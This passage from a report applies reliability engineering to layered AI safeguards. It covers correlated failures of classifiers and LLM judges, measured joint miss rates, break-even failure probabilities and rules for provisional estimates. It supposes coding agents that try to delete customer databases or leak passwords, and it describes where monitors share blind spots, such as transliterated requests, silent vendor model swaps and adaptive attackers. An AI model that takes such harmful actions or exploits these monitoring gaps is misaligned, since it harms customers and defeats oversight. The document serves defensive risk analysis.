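If different requests are hard for two classifiers, the pair can miss fewer requests than it would if the classifiers failed independently. Suppose the second misses 11% of the requests that are easy for the first and only 1% of those that are hard for the first. Its PFD is still 0.10, but both classifiers miss only 0.28% of requests. Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to programs developed by different methods. Their version replaces the variance with a covariance, which can be negative.

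### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Some software engineers had hoped to get very high reliability from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently.

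*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the design of Knight and Leveson's experiment. Twenty-seven students at two universities wrote the same program in Pascal without communicating with each other. The program had to decide from radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

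Each version was extremely reliable on its own, but two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers should use N-version programming with care and include dependent errors in any estimate of its reliability.

Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately. Hatton later argued that several versions are worth having even when they don't fail independently, because voting can still remove many errors.

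Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and found support for both sides. They used 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. If the programs had failed independently, at least two would have been expected to fail on the same input about 115 times, but this happened 429 times.

One geometric mistake caused most of the failures. The specification required the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which is larger when the points form an obtuse triangle. Several agents made this mistake in all three languages. There were 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had failures, and 81 of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

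Voting still reduced failures. Single programs failed on an average of 387 of the million inputs, and groups of three on an average of 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group of three 419 times. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average group would have failed less than once, an improvement of several hundredfold rather than the observed threefold.

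### Errors that language models share

Different language models often make the same errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On a second set of questions, mostly with ten options, the same comparison across 349 models gave 42%, against 13% by chance.

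Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. More accurate models may therefore make fewer errors but share a larger fraction of them.

Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and measured how often the wrong answers matched, so these figures are not joint miss rates. Two classifiers that miss the same dangerous request always give the same wrong answer, "allowed", so the important figure for a pair of classifiers is how often both miss.

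*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 15 models were all wrong on 1.6% of the questions. If each model had been wrong on half of the questions, independently of the others, all 15 would have been wrong on only 0.003%. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model, at 90.5%. Instead of using a vote, a system can stop a request when any one safeguard flags it. It then misses only what all the safeguards miss, but it also produces every safeguard's false alarms.

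*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured shared errors in a panel of language models acting as judges. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

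The average correlation between two judges' errors, r, was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would carry the same information as k correlated ones:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

At this correlation, even a very large panel would be equivalent to no more than about 2.6 independent judges. Other panels gave similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight judges are equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and *SynthAVE* (2026) estimates that 21 judges are equivalent to about 2.6. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and still 0.34 between judges from different families.

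A correlation also gives the joint miss rate of two safeguards with PFDs p₁ and p₂:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

With both PFDs at 0.1 and Kohli's correlation of 0.39, the probability that both safeguards fail is 0.045. This is only an illustration, because Kohli's correlation comes from models judging sentence pairs, which is a different task from classifying dangerous requests. People also disagreed about many of the sentence pairs, so some of the models' "errors" may have been defensible readings.

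### Measured joint miss rates

Yang tested five safeguards that check an AI agent's proposed action, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries it out. One was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in the action's text, and the other four were language models used as judges. Yang ran all five on the same 560 dangerous actions and measured how often they missed the same ones.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Predicted for both | Measured for both |
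|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5%, 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |
| Rules and a language-model judge | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |

When one of the two judges missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. The beta-factor model reproduces this only if β is about 0.46, which is above the 0.3 limit in the hardware scoring method.

Yang also converts each result into the number of independent safeguards, of the same average quality, that would give the measured rate. For the two judges this is

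ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3.

Pairs that combined a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek with one from another vendor came to between 1.3 and 1.4. Choosing the second judge from another company therefore made little difference. The rules and a judge together came to about two.

The result for the rules is encouraging but is based on only seven joint misses. A 95% interval for the joint rate runs from about 0.5% to 2.6%, so the true rate could be nearly twice the prediction. Yang set a formal test for independence before collecting the final data, and none of the pairs of rules and judge passed it, so Yang claims only to have detected no dependence. On 558 risky pieces of code that another team collected, every safeguard missed most cases, and the pairs of rules and judge were about halfway between complete dependence and independence.

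An independent safeguard can also add little protection. The original rules missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions mainly concerning cloud computing. Adding rules for cloud systems cut the rule set's overall miss rate by a fifth but stopped none of the actions that three judges and the original rules together had let through. Multiplying the miss rates would have implied the same one-fifth reduction for the combination.

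Yang estimated how much of the judges' shared failure came from difficulty, using the other safeguards' errors to identify hard actions. The estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which safeguards Yang included and how Yang counted misses. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and attributed only 7% to 14% of one panel's lost accuracy to difficulty. An action or sentence that people find clear may still be hard for most language models, so Kohli's measure could easily miss part of the effect.

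The miss rate also depends on how referrals to a human reviewer are counted. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. It missed 1.4% of the actions if a referral counts as a success, and 9.8% if it doesn't. Yang had no data on reviewers, so a company would have to find out how often its own staff stop the actions referred to them.

No attacker adapted to the safeguards in these tests. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) included an attacker that did, and the whole stack let through more than the rates measured separately for seven safeguards implied.

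### What AI safeguards have in common

Classifiers trained on the same data can have the same gaps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a request in transliterated Telugu, an Indian language. If the classifier for requests cannot read it, the classifier for answers cannot either, so miss rates measured in English are little help in estimating the combined risk in India.

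A shared base model is another cause of correlated failures. Developers often make classifiers by fine-tuning a general model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compares two judges that differed only in their random training seed. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models. Even nearly identical judges therefore make some different errors, and different models still have many errors in common.

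Using several vendors removes only part of the problem. In Kim and colleagues' two sets of questions, two models' agreement on wrong answers was higher if they came from the same company, by about 2 percentage points in one set and 7 in the other, but most of the agreement did not depend on sharing a company.

Configuration can matter more than any of these. Suppose that two classifiers each miss 2% of the dangerous requests they read, independently, but a badly configured server sends 3% of dangerous requests past both. The joint PFD is

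0.03 + 0.97 × 0.02² ≈ 0.030.

An analyst who measured each classifier separately, with the server fault included, would find a PFD of 0.049 for each and multiply the two to get 0.0024, but the true figure is about 13 times higher. Vendors can also change a safeguard without notice. For one of Yang's judges, the service used a different model version from the one Yang had requested in 50 of 112 batches, and usually only the log showed the change. A company that chose two different models for diversity could therefore end up using the same model for both safeguards.

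### Independence in AI risk models

Most AI risk models assume that their inputs are independent, an assumption that Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. For example, a language model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection, so an attacker's chances of success at both steps rise together. But Jackson and colleagues warn that modelling such links can add parameters so uncertain that doing so defeats its purpose.

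This warning is fair for models with dozens of inputs that may depend on one another, but less convincing for a few safeguards in a row, where one extra parameter may be enough. Leaving out β amounts to setting it to zero. If an analyst knows only that β is between 0.1 and 0.5 for three safeguards, each with a PFD of 0.1, the joint PFD is between 0.011 and 0.05. That range is wide, but assuming independence gives 0.001, which is far below it.

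Without evidence about dependence, an analyst can still set an upper limit on the probability that several safeguards all fail. They cannot all fail more often than the best one does, so the limit is the lowest PFD in the group, provided that PFD is correct. In the bowtie model of losing control of AI, crediting only the best safeguard against each threat raises the estimate from 12.4% to about 38%. The true figure could be anywhere below 38%, but the difference shows how much of the reported safety comes from assuming independence.

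### Grounds for multiplying

The most direct evidence comes from running all the safeguards on the same demands and counting the demands that get past every safeguard. Testers can then treat the stack as a single safeguard, which needs as many failure-free demands as any other to support a given failure rate. The analyst no longer has to multiply the safeguards' separate failure rates.

If the test contains few hard cases, safeguards can look independent because they have little chance to fail together. Testers can reduce this problem by measuring the joint miss rate separately for each kind of request.

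*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* does a similar calculation with assumed numbers, multiplying the safeguards' miss rates separately for each class of request. It assumes that access controls, which limit what data the system can reach, stop 98% of unauthorised retrievals and nothing in any other class. Separating the classes avoids crediting a safeguard with stopping requests it cannot handle. The calculation still assumes independence within each class, so a class that mixes easy and hard requests will reintroduce the error.

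Joint testing becomes impractical for very reliable safeguards. Two independent safeguards with PFDs of 0.001 would fail together once in a million demands, and confirming that rate would take about three million demands without a joint failure. Life-critical software needs still higher reliability, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments at that level cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. They also think the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom.

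Below that level, using different mechanisms gives a reason to expect fewer shared failures. The hard-wired backup at Sizewell B cannot contain a programming error, and a permission system that blocks an agent from deleting a database does so however persuasively the agent describes the deletion. Yang recommends choosing safeguards for such differences and then measuring the assembled stack. Measurement is necessary because two mechanisms that look unrelated may still depend on the same server, permissions file or person to answer their alarms.

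## What decisions a rough estimate can support

Companies often have to make decisions about an AI system before anyone has tested its safeguards together on the same demands. How good an estimate they need depends on whether they are screening scenarios for closer analysis, ranking possible improvements, or deciding whether to accept the remaining risk.

The main positions on generic values differ partly because their supporters have different decisions in mind, and a number that is good enough for one decision may be useless for another. Bridges and Dowell intended LOPA for the few scenarios that confuse a HAZOP team, though engineers also use it to decide how reliable a trip must be. EPRI wants analysts to vary a summary number to find out which parts of a digital system they need to model in detail. Littlewood and Strigini write mostly about systems that must almost never fail, where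 a regulator has to accept or refuse the risk.

### The break-even PFD

Suppose that a company's coding agents try 100 times a year to do something seriously harmful, such as deleting a customer's database. Two classifiers check each action before the agent carries it out. A failure is a harmful action that both classifiers miss, and the company will tolerate one a year. Dividing this limit by the number of demands, as for the trip on Beedle's vessel, gives the highest joint PFD that the company can accept:

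break-even PFD = 1 ÷ 100 = 0.01.

The company can calculate the break-even PFD before anyone has estimated how good the classifiers are, or even before it buys them, but it needs to know the number of demands. With 200 attempts a year, the break-even PFD would be 0.005.

The company can then compare any estimate of the joint PFD with 0.01.

| Assumption about the two classifiers | Joint PFD | Failures per year |
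|---|---|---|
| No credit for either | 1 | 100 |
| Credit for only one, with a PFD of 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Each has a PFD of 0.1, but they miss many of the same hard cases | 0.068 | 6.8 |
| Each has a PFD of 0.1 and they fail independently | 0.01 | 1 |

Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) describe a similar calculation for nuclear plants in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, which the NRC publishes as NUREG-1855 for plant owners who use a risk model to justify a change to their plant. In one example, the model gives a core damage frequency of 3 per 100,000 years and the limit is 5 per 100,000 years, so the risk can rise by a factor of about 1.7 before it reaches the limit. The analyst sets the uncertain probability of a basic event to 1 and recalculates the risk. If the risk rises by less than a factor of 1.7, no value of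 that probability could change the decision. If it rises by more, the analyst can find the "transitional" probability at which the plant crosses the limit, and ask whether any realistic model would give a value that high.

For the coding agents, the uncertain event is that both classifiers miss a harmful action. Setting its probability to 1 gives 100 failures a year, and the transitional probability is 0.01. A value above 0.01 is realistic, since two language-model judges that Yang tested both missed 5.2% of dangerous actions. The company therefore can't treat the joint PFD as minor.

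Drouin and colleagues tell analysts to set the probabilities of several events to 1 at the same time if one doubtful assumption affects them all. Setting either classifier's PFD to 1 and leaving the other at 0.1 gives 10 failures a year. Setting both to 1 gives the 100 failures that could follow if both classifiers were useless against the same attack.

### Screening scenarios

Analysts screen scenarios to find those that the detailed model can safely leave out. Some can be ruled out without arithmetic, such as avalanches at a plant in the middle of a desert. For others, Drouin and colleagues recommend starting with a bounding analysis, which combines the worst credible outcome with the highest credible frequency. For fires in one room, the analyst might assume that every fire destroys all the equipment there and that nothing puts it out. If the risk is still negligible, the analyst can leave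 these fires out. Otherwise, the analyst can try again with less pessimistic assumptions, and eventually with realistic ones.

The most pessimistic assumption about a safeguard is a PFD of 1. On that assumption the coding agents cause 100 failures a year, so the company can tell, without estimating anything about the classifiers, that the scenario needs closer analysis. A scenario with 0.005 demands a year could be left out however bad the safeguards were. If the analyst had credited both classifiers and assumed independence, the estimate for the coding agents would have been exactly at the limit. Someone might then have dropped the scenario without checking whether the classifiers really fail independently.

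A PFD of 1 also covers failure modes that nobody has thought of, which bounding analyses usually don't. Drouin and colleagues say that bounding analyses work only for omissions that analysts know about, and leave the unknown ones to other methods such as safety margins. Even a known omission is easy to bound badly. If a model leaves out pipe breaks and the analyst considers only breaks between 8 and 24 inches across, the result isn't bounding, because a smaller or larger break might be worse. A classifier's miss rate on the hardest available test set has the same weakness, since users may find harder requests. No PFD can correct for an undercount of demands. If the agents make 300 harmful attempts a year and the company knows of 100, even its most pessimistic estimate, with a PFD of 1, is only a third of what it should be.

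Small scenarios can also add up. Drouin and colleagues advise that each accident sequence an analyst leaves out should contribute less than 1% of the core damage frequency for that type of hazard, and all the omitted sequences together less than 5%. The second rule keeps analysts from splitting a large scenario into pieces small enough to drop. Suppose the company applies these percentages to its limit of one failure a year, and has 20 scenarios with 0.005 demands a year each. Each scenario passes the 1% test, but together they come to 0.1 a year, or 10% of the limit, so the company could leave out only about half of them.

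Some of the nuclear criteria give limited credit for safeguards. An initiating event that happens less than once in a million years can be a candidate for omission if core damage would also require at least two independent sets of safety equipment to fail, and if the event is rare compared with the plant's total core damage frequency. For an event that happens less than once in 100 million years, the analyst doesn't need to consider the safeguards.

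### Ranking improvements

Pessimistic values cause more trouble when a company is deciding where to spend money. Suppose that the agents also try 20 times a year to send passwords to outsiders, and that nobody has tested the safeguards against this. If the company assumes that those safeguards stop nothing, it will estimate 20 leaks a year, compared with 6.8 deletions if the two classifiers have a joint PFD of 0.068. Leaks would then seem to make up three quarters of all failures. If the untested safeguards really have a joint PFD of 0.05, there is only one leak a year, and deletions make up 87% of failures. Halving the deletions would appear to reduce failures by 13%, when it would actually reduce them by 44%.

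Models of fires in nuclear plants have this problem. Analysts often give no credit to equipment that could help after a fire, because they would first have to find out where its cables run. Drouin and colleagues accept adding the resulting frequency to a more realistic figure for other accidents, but warn that the total may hide what drives the risk. They see a conservative estimate as mainly useful for showing that a contribution to the risk is small. It is a poor guide to which of two contributions is larger.

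An estimate can be too inaccurate to use as an absolute figure and still rank options correctly. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a lower bound or an estimate of direction may be enough for choosing between mitigations, while setting or enforcing a risk threshold may require conservative assumptions and upper bounds. They infer this from the different uses of risk models and did not test it. They also say that more research is needed on how accurate a model must be for each use.

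The suggestion is right for errors that affect every option equally. If the coding agents make 300 attempts a year instead of 100, the benefit of each improvement triples and their ranking stays the same. But suppose the company can afford only one of two improvements, either a third classifier, also with a PFD of 0.1, or a permission rule that blocks half of all harmful actions regardless of how they look.

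| | Classifiers fail independently | Classifiers miss the same hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per year now | 1 | 6.8 |
| With a third classifier | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| With the permission rule | 0.5 | 3.4 |

The third classifier is better if the failures are independent, and the permission rule is better if they are mostly shared. The company can choose between them without a precise joint PFD, but it needs to know which column is closer to the truth. A lower bound on the risk can also mislead if the model leaves out more of the scenarios that one option would prevent than of those the other would prevent.

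### Accepting the risk

With two independent classifiers, each with a PFD of 0.1, the company meets its limit exactly, so any shared failures would put it over. If their joint PFD is 0.068, there are 6.8 failures a year and the decision reverses, even though each classifier still has a PFD of 0.1 when tested alone.

If the company follows the advice to use an upper bound, it can credit only one classifier, which gives 10 failures a year. It should not accept the risk on that basis. The risk might still be acceptable, because the real joint PFD could be well below 0.01, but the company would need evidence to say so.

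The break-even value determines how much evidence the company needs. In 300 representative tests, a pair of classifiers with a joint PFD of 0.068 would fail about 20 times and a pair at 0.01 about three times, so a test of this size would easily distinguish them. Showing with 95% confidence that the joint PFD is below 0.01 is harder, because it takes about 300 tests with no failures. Even a pair at 0.001 would pass this test only about 74% of the time. The company should therefore aim for a joint PFD well below the break-even value if it wants to be able to show that its safeguards meet it.

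Drouin and colleagues likewise expect more justification the closer a result comes to the limit. If the result is well below it, a qualitative argument that the uncertainties don't affect the decision is generally enough. If the uncertainties could push the result past the limit, the plant's owner has to analyse them, monitor performance or take extra precautions. One such precaution is a fire watch, in which someone patrols an area to spot fires early. It helps with slow-growing fires, but not with a high-energy electrical arc. Similarly, an employee who reads the agents' logs every evening might catch a slow leak of data, but would be too late to stop a deletion.

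The owner can also narrow the proposal so that it no longer depends on the missing analysis. For example, if the risk model doesn't cover fires, the owner can leave fire-protection equipment unchanged. The company with the coding agents could revoke the agents' permission to delete data on most of its systems. If this reduced harmful attempts from 100 a year to 10, the break-even PFD would rise to 0.1. One classifier might then be enough, if the remaining attempts were no harder to detect than the original ones.

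### Conditions for provisional use

A company that can't wait for full evidence may want to use a provisional PFD, but provisional numbers can become permanent. LOPA's value for relief valves, for example, went uncorrected for 14 years. Nuclear regulators still find some provisional methods useful. NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for its analysts, contains an "interim approach" to common-cause failures that affect several reactors on one site, although calling the approach interim doesn't set a date for replacing it.

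Advice from Drouin and colleagues and from Jackson and colleagues suggests five conditions for using provisional probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) for AI safeguards, although neither group proposes rules for this. The conditions are a stated source, a bounding value, expiry whenever a model changes, a cap on total credit and a trigger for full analysis. Some of them are better than others at keeping a provisional value from becoming permanent.

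The source of the estimate is the easiest of these to require. The company would record where the value came from, what it covers and what evidence should replace it. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants wanted this information for every assumption in a risk model, along with a level of confidence. The NRC asks analysts who depart from its handbook to document the change so that reviewers can follow it.

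But a record doesn't ensure that anyone replaces the value. The bowtie model of losing control of AI uses many ranges that, according to its appendix, have no direct source. Nuclear designers have a stronger incentive to follow up. Before a reactor is built, they have to use generic data and assume that the builders will follow the drawings. Drouin and colleagues want them to document such assumptions and check them once the information becomes available. They also warn that the regulator will hold designers to these assumptions as the design moves towards loading fuel. An AI developer could similarly tie its checks to a release date.

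Keeping a value permanently does less harm if it is truly bounding, because the company then overstates its risk. The company also has a reason to collect better data, since it may otherwise have to buy safeguards it doesn't need. The 0.01 for relief valves gave plants no such reason, because many valve systems performed worse than that. However, a value can stop being bounding without anyone changing it. Drouin and colleagues give the example of an analyst who ignores tornadoes because barriers protect the plant from flying debris. The assumption fails if workers temporarily move a barrier. A permanent bounding value would also keep distorting rankings, so the company should keep a separate, realistic estimate for ranking.

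The most direct answer to the objection is to make provisional values expire. A value would lapse whenever the company changed a classifier or the agent that the classifier monitors. The PFD must then return to 1, so that the company has a reason to test again. The estimate for the coding agents would go back to 100 failures a year until someone ran new tests. If a manager could renew the old value with a signature, renewal would soon become a formality. The company also has to notice the change, and it may not if a vendor switches models without telling its customers.

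A value can also lapse for reasons other than a change to the model. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe did not agree on how often to update risk models, but they generally thought that important new evidence should prompt an update and that fixed dates alone were not enough. Possible prompts include a much more capable model, a new kind of attack or the failure of a central assumption. An expiry date is still useful as a backstop, because attackers may find a new method without the company hearing of it. The participants also worried that the people who build risk models and test AI systems have too few resources to keep up. If so, many values would lapse before anyone was free to replace them, and managers would press for extensions.

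A cap would limit the combined credit given to untested safeguards. Human reliability analysis offers a precedent. Drouin and colleagues suggest that the combined probability of all the human errors in one accident sequence should not go below one in 100,000 unless the analyst has studied in detail how the errors depend on each other. One reason is that the separate estimates may leave out shared causes, such as an operator falling ill during the accident. That figure comes from work on reactor operators and is not evidence of what the cap for classifiers should be.

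People have often come to treat claim limits as estimates, and the same could happen with this cap. The company can reduce the danger by setting the cap above the break-even PFD. With a cap of 0.1, the calculated failure rate for the coding agents would stay at 10 a year however many untested classifiers the company added, so provisional credit alone could never justify accepting the risk. For a scenario with five demands a year, the calculated rate would be 0.5 failures a year, which is within the limit. The cap would still be too generous if the safeguards' actual PFD were above 0.1, but about 30 representative demands without a joint failure would be enough to support that figure.

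The last condition is a rule for when the company must replace the provisional value with the full analysis. A simple rule would be to start the analysis if any PFD that the company can't rule out would reverse its decision. Under this rule, the coding agents need the full analysis immediately, because 0.01 and 0.068 are both plausible. A scenario that stays within the limit even at a PFD of 1 never needs it, so keeping the rough value permanently would do no harm. People may disagree about which PFDs the company can rule out, so someone other than the team that wants to release the product should decide. The workshop participants similarly thought that auditors should not also sell services to the developers they audit.

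Experience in service can provide another trigger. Drouin and colleagues describe how plants relax the special quality rules for less important equipment. No accepted model predicts how much less reliable the equipment will become, so the plant assumes that the equipment's failure probability rises by a certain factor, shows that the risk would stay low, and then monitors the equipment to check that the real increase is no larger. Drouin and colleagues add that this works only if the plant can measure performance and will collect enough data to judge it.

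An AI company may not collect enough data from real demands. Suppose the joint PFD in the scenario with five demands a year is really 0.3 rather than 0.1. The company would then average 1.5 failures a year, which is over its limit. But about half the time it would see at most one failure in the first year, and it would miss even that one if nobody noticed the damage. When demands are rare, the trigger has to come mainly from regular tests, with enough hard cases to show whether the safeguards fail together.
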